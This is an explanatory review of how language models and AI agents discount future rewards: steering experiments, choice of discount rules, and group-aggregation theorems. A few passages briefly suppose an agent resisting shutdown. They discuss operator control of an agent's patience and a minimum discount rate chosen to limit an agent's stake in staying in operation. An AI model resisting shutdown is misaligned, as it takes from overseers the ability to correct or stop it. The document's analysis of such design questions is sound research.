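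How the options are presented can also affect the measurements. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on financial risk rather than delay. The models ranked investments consistently, but reordering the options or adding a clearly worse third one could change how strongly they preferred one investment to another. This changed their choices only when two options were almost equally attractive. Discount rate estimates depend on such cases, because researchers look for the sum at which a model switches from one payment to the other.

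### Whether a model would change its plans

As with Halevy's students, choices made at a single date can't show whether a model would later abandon its plans. The studies by Mazeika and colleagues and by Fish and colleagues always made the earlier payment immediate, so they also didn't test whether a model becomes more patient when both payments are further away.

How a language model's answers will change from one date to another is partly predictable. Unless its developers retrain it, the same prompt will produce the same distribution of answers in June as in January. If the prompt gives no date and measures every delay from the present, the model will apply the same discounting rule each time. By Halevy's result, a declining discount rate would then make it time-inconsistent.

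An agent in the middle of a long task may know the date and have notes on its earlier plan, and these could lead it to keep to the plan even if a fresh copy of the model would choose differently. Researchers could test this by having an agent make a plan, letting simulated weeks pass without relevant news, and then offering it the same choice again. The marshmallow test has repeated decisions, but it can't reveal this kind of inconsistency because, with its rewards, a sliding hyperbolic discounter that starts by waiting will go on waiting.

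### Changing a model's patience from the inside

Researchers can also shift a model's choices without changing the prompt. Mráz and Shenk ran Qwen3-32B on pairs of answers to the same question, such as "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" and "What position we want in 10 years". They recorded the model's internal activity for each answer and subtracted the average for the short-term answers from the average for the long-term ones. The difference is a direction in the model's activity that they could add or subtract while the model answered new questions.

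The strongest push towards long-term answers reduced the average multiple the model required for waiting from 2.7 to 1.1, equivalent to a rate of about 6% a year. An equally strong push the other way raised it to 8.3, and the model then always recommended taking the money now over waiting ten years, even for 100 times as much. Pushes of the same size in random directions had smaller and less consistent effects. However, the strongest pushes were very large compared with the model's normal activity, and the direction may represent more than time, since long-term answers also tend to be more abstract.

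The same direction affected the model's planning. On 180 travel-planning tasks, a moderate push towards the long term increased the share of common-sense checks that the model's itineraries passed, and a push towards the short term reduced it. The strongest long-term push also made the plans worse, probably because it disrupted the model's writing in general. A developer who adjusted a model to give more patient financial advice could therefore change how it performs unrelated tasks.

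Rios-Sialer and colleagues did something similar with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Their best setting multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, and stronger steering damaged the quality of the text. They could predict from the model's activity whether an answer was short-term or long-term with 99% accuracy. Prediction was easiest at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. The activity also separated time horizons ranging from seconds to centuries. Yet this was the model that ignored the deadline half the time, so finding a representation of time inside a model doesn't show that the model will use it when it chooses.

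Further training is a more lasting way to set a preference. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards several target levels of risk aversion, and its later choices matched them closely. Their method might also work for discount rates, but developers would first have to choose a target rate.

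## Choosing a discount rule for an AI that acts for people

An AI that manages a pension fund or advises a government has to weigh benefits in later years against benefits in earlier ones. Its designers can write a discount curve into its objective, or they can have it value all years equally and forecast which benefits will arrive. An agent revises its forecasts when it gets new evidence but normally keeps its objective, so a mistake in the objective is harder to correct.

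### What the agent can learn and what its designers must decide

Most of the reasons to discount depend at least partly on facts.

| Reason to discount | What the agent can forecast | What its designers must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The chance that the benefit never arrives | Nothing |
| Returns elsewhere | What the money would otherwise earn | Nothing |
| Growth | How rich people will be | How fast extra consumption loses value |
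| Pure time preference | Nothing | Whether later wellbeing counts for less |

Parfit (1983), in *Energy policy and the further future*, argued for considering each reason for discounting separately. A distant benefit is often less certain than a near one, but we should then adjust for its probability rather than its date. People can invest money and earn a return, which is a reason to discount money but not health or a clean environment.

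A single discount rate can't account for risks of loss that differ from one asset to another. Suppose a stock of vaccines has a 10% chance per year of spoiling, and a sea wall has a 0.5% chance per year of failing. After 50 years, the vaccines have less than a 1% chance of being usable, and the wall has a 78% chance of still standing. A general discount rate of 3% would give both a weight of 22%. If the agent's forecasts already include these losses, discounting for them would also count them twice.

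Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter went further and proposed leaving discounting out of the objective. Lattimore and Hutter explain that the environment itself can make late rewards smaller or riskier, in more complicated ways than any discount curve can. But an undiscounted sum may be infinite, so the proposal works only in environments where expected rewards eventually shrink.

Lattimore and Hutter also point out that an explicit discount lets an agent's operators directly adjust how short-sighted the agent is. Without one, the agent becomes more patient whenever it learns that the world is safer than it had estimated, and its operators could reverse this only by misleading it. Designers who want that control could add a limit to the objective, such as a fixed end date, and keep it separate from the agent's estimates of risk so that changing the limit doesn't distort the agent's forecasts.

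### Risks that the agent can change

The case for treating hazard as a belief is strongest when the agent can affect the hazard. Suppose humanity enjoys 1 unit of wellbeing a year and faces a constant 1% annual risk of extinction, so the expected total is 100 units. A safety measure that cut the risk to 0.1% would raise the total to 1,000. If the designers had written the 1% into the objective as a fixed discount rate, the agent would calculate a total of 100 with or without the measure and wouldn't give up anything for it. It would also accept a technology that produced 5 extra units immediately but doubled the risk, although this would nearly halve the expected total.

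In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) describe a similar problem in people. In their model, someone who comes to think extinction is more likely discounts the future more steeply, and so has less reason to invest in anything long-term, including preventing extinction. They allow one exception, for people who believe that a particular measure will lower the risk. But people consider preventive measures because they might lower the risk, so the exception covers most of the decisions that matter.

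Part of the paradox remains even for an agent that reasons correctly. Permanently lowering the annual risk from 0.2% to 0.1% adds 500 units to the expected total, while lowering it from 1% to 0.9% adds only 11, because the remaining risk will probably end everything fairly soon. Removing the risk for a single year adds about 1 unit at any starting level, since a higher risk makes disaster more likely but leaves proportionally less future to lose.

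Growiec and Prettner call beliefs about the risk of extinction highly speculative, because extinction can happen only once and hasn't happened yet. If the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, the expected total is 550 units, about three times the 182 that the average risk of 0.55% would give. An agent that is unsure about the risk of extinction will therefore discount at a declining rate, as it would for any other unknown hazard.

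The discount rate also depends on whose survival the agent counts. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a selfish person discounts for both their own death and human extinction. A planner who cares about everyone in a population of constant size discounts only for extinction, because births replace deaths. By the same reasoning, an AI that acts for people should discount for the chance that a benefit won't reach them. It should discount for the chance of being switched off only if nobody else would carry on its work.

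### Whether later wellbeing should count for less

Once the agent's beliefs account for the factual reasons to discount, its designers still have to choose a rate of pure time preference. Ramsey thought any rate above zero was indefensible, and Parfit wrote about grave harms to later people, such as deaths from escaped radiation, which don't seem less bad because they happen later. He and the economist Tyler Cowen asked readers to imagine learning at 21 that they would soon die of cancer because Cleopatra had wanted a second helping of dessert. At a rate of 1% a year, one death in her time would count as much as 485 million deaths 2,000 years later.

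*Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves, 2017) surveys the arguments on both sides. One defence of a positive rate is that if people may favour their own families and friends over strangers, as is commonly held, then perhaps they may also favour their own generation. The usual reply is that this permits people to be partial but doesn't make a stranger's wellbeing any less valuable.

Moral philosophers broadly agree on a zero rate of pure time preference, but Mogensen suggests in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that they may have neglected agent-relative reasons for a positive one, which depend on a person's own relationships. Parfit had objected that such reasons don't justify discounting grave harms. For example, a father may pay for his own child's education before a stranger's, but he may not poison the stranger's water to do it.

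Partiality is also a poor argument for a constant rate. People may care more about their grandchildren than about their descendants in 2300, but those born in 2300 and 2400 are equally strangers to them. A discount based on closeness should therefore stop growing after a few generations, which means its rate should fall to zero.

The people who will bear the distant costs can't vote yet, which weakens the democratic argument for following citizens' own impatience. This suggests that an AI should distinguish decisions that affect only the user from decisions that affect others. An assistant that plans a user's holidays and savings can reasonably follow that user's impatience, because the same person gets the benefits and bears the costs. That reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that advises on where to bury nuclear waste, because its advice also affects future generations. It is also harder for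 an AI to claim a special relationship with the present generation, unless it does so on behalf of the people it serves.

### How a small credence in a low rate takes over

Designers who find neither side fully convincing might have the agent divide its confidence between several rates and average the discount factors. Suppose the agent has 99% credence in a rate of 4% and 1% in a rate of zero. As in Weitzman's average, the lowest rate gains weight as the delay grows. The zero rate has more than half of the total weight after about 115 years, when 0.99e^(−0.04t) falls below 0.01, and 97% after 200 years. If the credence in zero is one in 10,000, its share passes half after 230 years, and if it is one in a million, after 345. Each tenfold cut in the credence delays that point by about 58 years.

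Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, show how much this matters when the rates belong to different people. They took a survey of almost 80,000 members of the public and rescaled the answers to match the range that economists gave in Drupp and colleagues' survey. They then used each respondent's preferences to estimate the damage done by a tonne of carbon. These estimates averaged $30.50, while using everyone's average preferences gave $5.40. The median estimate was $7, and 77% of respondents had estimates below $30.50, so a patient minority accounts for most of the average.

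Dong and colleagues defend this result by arguing that impatient people put almost no weight on the distant future, so averaging "emphasizes the preferences of those who hold a stake". They also borrow a less favorable term for the long-run outcome, a "dictatorship of the patient".

The defence works well for choices between distant outcomes. If the agent has to decide whether a risk should fall in year 300 or year 400, someone with a rate of 4% hardly cares, so it makes sense to defer to people who do. But most decisions about the distant future also require a sacrifice today, which matters to impatient people. The agent in the example would give up 1 unit now for anything over 100 units at any later date. Yet it is 99% confident in a view on which 100 units in 500 years are worth about two ten-millionths of a unit now, and on that view almost the whole sacrifice is wasted.

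Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If an AI pooled the discount rates its users reported, a user who wanted more influence over long-term decisions could claim a rate of zero, or even a negative one.

Designers could limit the influence of low rates in several ways. The table applies three of them to the same agent, which expects a benefit of 1 unit a year for 10,000 years. The minimum rate replaces the zero rate with 1%. The end date gives no weight to anything after year 200. "Equal totals" scales the two views before averaging them, so that each assigns the same total value to the 10,000 years.

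| Rule | Value today of one unit in 150 years | Value today of one unit in 500 years | Low-rate view's share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.0125 | 0.0100 | 80% |
| Minimum rate of 1% | 0.0047 | 0.00007 | 4% |
| End date in year 200 | 0.0125 | 0 | 7% |
| Equal totals | 0.0025 | 0.00003 | 1% |

The plain average relies on a scaling, just as equal totals does. It assumes that one unit today matters equally on both views, and no fact about the world makes this true. Under equal totals, each view's share of the total value matches the agent's confidence in it, and the zero-rate view overtakes the other after 265 years instead of 115. The weakness of equal totals is that its results depend on how long the future is expected to last.

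An end date is simple and, if tied to the calendar, time-consistent. But it would let the agent approve a waste store that was certain to leak the year after that date. A minimum rate avoids this abrupt cutoff and also rules out negative rates. It limits how much the agent could gain by staying in operation, which makes it attractive to designers worried that the agent might resist shutdown. However, it excludes the rate that Ramsey and most moral philosophers think correct. A minimum rate is therefore easier to defend as a restriction on what the agent may do on its own initiative than as an opinion about what future lives are worth. People could still decide about projects lasting many centuries, as Britain's reviewers wanted officials to do.

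### Why a group can't simply average its rates

An AI that serves several people faces a further problem even if each of them is consistent. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2012) gives the example of Constantine, who has a discount factor of 0.5 per period, and Patience, who has one of 0.8. They share everything they consume, and a planner weights their preferences equally.

The planner first chooses between 10 units now and 15 units in the next period. The 15 is worth 7.5 to Constantine and 12 to Patience, an average of 9.75, so the planner takes the 10. If both options are delayed by one period, the 10 is worth 6.5 on average and the 15 is worth 6.675, so the planner prefers to wait. Combining their preferences makes the planner reverse its choice, which neither Constantine nor Patience would ever do. With many people whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and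 1, the planner's discount curve is exactly hyperbolic, for the same reason that Fedus and colleagues could build a hyperbola from many values of γ.

Jackson and Yariv show that a planner who uses a constant discount factor halfway between the two extremes can reject an option that everyone prefers. Suppose one person has a factor of 0 and cares only about today, another has a factor of 1 and cares about all periods equally, and the planner uses 0.5. The group can consume either 1, 1 and 1 over three periods or 1.1, 0.4 and 1.6. Both people prefer the second option, but the planner chooses the first because it values the first at 1.75 and the second at 1.7.

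| | 1, 1, 1 | 1.1, 0.4, 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a factor of 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Person with a factor of 1 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Planner with a factor of 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.7 |

Both people prefer the second plan, and the planner picks the first.

Their theorem generalises the example. If people have different discount factors, any time-consistent method of combining their preferences that never overrules a unanimous group must copy the preferences of one person, the dictator. The proof relies on an older result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which shows that the kind of consistency they require forces the group to use a single constant factor. If that factor differs from every member's, there are always two plans like those in the table, where everyone prefers one and the planner chooses the other.

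Using the median person's rate satisfies both conditions, but only because it makes the median person the dictator. Voting on each plan separately doesn't help either. Jackson and Yariv prove that if a voting rule never lets one person overrule all the others, it will produce cyclic preferences for some combinations of discount factors. A trader could exploit these preferences in the same way as those of Gustafsson's professor.

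### Carrying weights forward or resetting them

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, found a way out. Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency also assumes that the planner applies the same rule at every date. If the planner can change the weights on different people over time, it can listen to everyone and still keep to its plans. The weights must change in one particular way. After τ periods, the weight on person i has to be proportional to

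wᵢβᵢ^τ

where wᵢ is the person's original weight and βᵢ is their discount factor.

In the example, the weights after one period are proportional to 0.5 for Constantine and 0.8 for Patience, so Constantine gets 38% and Patience 62%. The 15 units are now worth 10.3 on average, so the planner waits for them as planned. If the planner had reset the weights to 50% each, it would have taken the 10 units.

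An agent facing an unknown hazard would use the same formula to update its beliefs, but here the agent has learned nothing. Surviving for a century is evidence that the world is safe, but not that patient people are right. The weights shift only because the agent is keeping to a plan that gave Constantine more of what he wanted early on. His share of the weight falls to 9% after five periods and below 1% after ten.

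Whether it is fair to keep people's original weights or reset them later depends on who the people are. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A planner who reset the weights ten years later would see two sisters with equal claims and unequal wealth, and would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find this unjust, and if Bertha expected it, she would have little reason to save. An AI that manages money for a fixed group, such as a household, should therefore keep the original weights.

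Their other example is a country that finds enough oil to last for generations. The citizens alive at any time decide how much to extract, and they have no reason to accept weights their great-grandparents chose. Millner and Heal think it's realistic to assume such a country would reset the weights, but they don't claim that this is the right way to treat the generations involved.

The distinction also changes how to read Jackson and Yariv's laboratory results. They report that three quarters of the subjects who chose on behalf of a group showed a present bias and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. But, as Millner and Heal object, these were one-off choices, like those in Thaler's experiment, so they can't show time inconsistency.

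### What this requires of an AI's reward

The standard reward in reinforcement learning is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, assumes that the agent and the people it serves all obey the usual axioms of expected utility, that the agent keeps to its plans, and that it is indifferent between two options whenever everyone it serves is. If people's discount factors can differ and everyone's preferences count, no Markovian reward meets these conditions.

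Pitis illustrates the problem with a person who has two aims. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 per day with a discount factor of 0.5, and working gives 0.3 per day with a factor of 0.9. Working every day is worth 3.00 in total, playing every day is worth 1.00, and playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20, the most of any plan. An agent that adds the two values will play today. Tomorrow it will face the same choice and play again, so it ends up playing every day, which is worth only 1.00.

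The solution is to multiply the weight on each aim by its own discount factor after every step. On the second day, playing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works. This makes the reward for playing non-Markovian, because it depends on elapsed time as well as the current state, but the agent needs to store only one extra number for each aim or person. Moghimi and colleagues' agent changed its weights on different values of γ in the same way.

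Pitis is uneasy that a perfectly consistent agent always follows the preferences people had at the first step, even if they change their minds or new people replace them. One remedy is to reset the weights every N steps, although in the example the agent would then play again after each reset. Pitis prefers to let the old weights fade by having the agent, at each step, mix the weights it has carried forward with the weights people would choose now.

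In the table's example, the person starts out preferring to play daily, but over the first ten steps comes to prefer playing once every ten steps. The last column shows how good each outcome is by the person's original preferences.

| Share of the old weights kept at each step | What the agent does | Value by the original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
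| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

Keeping 98% of the old weights reduces the value to the original person by less than a thousandth, and the later preferences still prevail eventually. An AI that serves several generations could use the same compromise. This gives up strict consistency, but gradual changes should allow fewer of the wasteful reversals that come from starting afresh every day.

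Pitis's method fixes how the weights change relative to one another but leaves the agent's overall discount factor open, and Pitis insists that choosing this factor is a moral question, not a technical one. Pitis also notes that the impossibility would disappear if there were one correct rate of time preference that the agent could apply on everyone's behalf. Whether that rate is zero therefore affects how complicated the agent has to be, as well as how much weight it gives the future. An AI that used zero for everyone's wellbeing wouldn't need shifting weights, but its designers would be overruling people who are impatient about their own lives.

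### Learning people's discounting from what they do

An AI needs to know people's own discount rates before it can act on them. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer someone's goals from their behaviour, usually by assuming that they discount exponentially. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) examines this kind of inference without that assumption.

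They give the example of a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and enjoying the results at the step after that is worth 30. A person who discounts by 1/(1+t) values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 and would like to join. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. What they do depends on how they handle the conflict:

- A resolute person joins and exercises.
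- A naive person joins and then goes home.
- A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins.

An observer who sees someone walk past the gym can't tell whether that person is a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter or an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.5, for whom the plan is worth −1.5. The hyperbolic discounter would welcome help keeping to a plan, while the exponential discounter doesn't want to join at all.

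Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. When people don't discount exponentially, even unlimited observations of their behaviour may not reveal enough about their goals to identify the best policy for them. A better algorithm can't fix this, because the missing information isn't in the behaviour. An AI would need other evidence, and the obvious way to get it is to ask people what they want, including whether they would like to be held to their plans.

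An AI that only needs to predict people may manage with a cruder model. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) simulates an app that encourages people to do physical therapy. The simulated people discount hyperbolically and may choose a nearby distraction, such as television, over a larger but more distant goal. At each step the app can send a message that makes them temporarily more patient. It is worse for the app to miss someone who needs a message than to annoy someone with an unnecessary one.

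Moore and colleagues prove that an app can treat hyperbolic discounters as exponential ones without missing anyone who needs a message, as long as it picks the right rate and assumes that its messages work well. A constant rate of k is high enough, because a hyperbolic discounter's rate never exceeds k. But at that rate the app underestimates people's patience and sends too many messages. Moore and colleagues also derive a different constant rate that avoids some of the unnecessary messages.

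When the app had to learn its environment as it went, the exponential model did better than the correct hyperbolic one, even if the app had each person's true k. The hyperbolic model predicted people's values more accurately but led the app to miss more people who needed help. Moore and colleagues tested this only on simulated people in small environments, so real users may differ.

An AI can predict people's choices well and still not know which of their preferences to serve. The app's designers had already decided to treat therapy as the goal and television as a distraction. That is a fair reading of what a patient wants if they chose the app to help them recover. But if an employer or an insurer installed it, the same messages would push people towards someone else's idea of how patient they should be.
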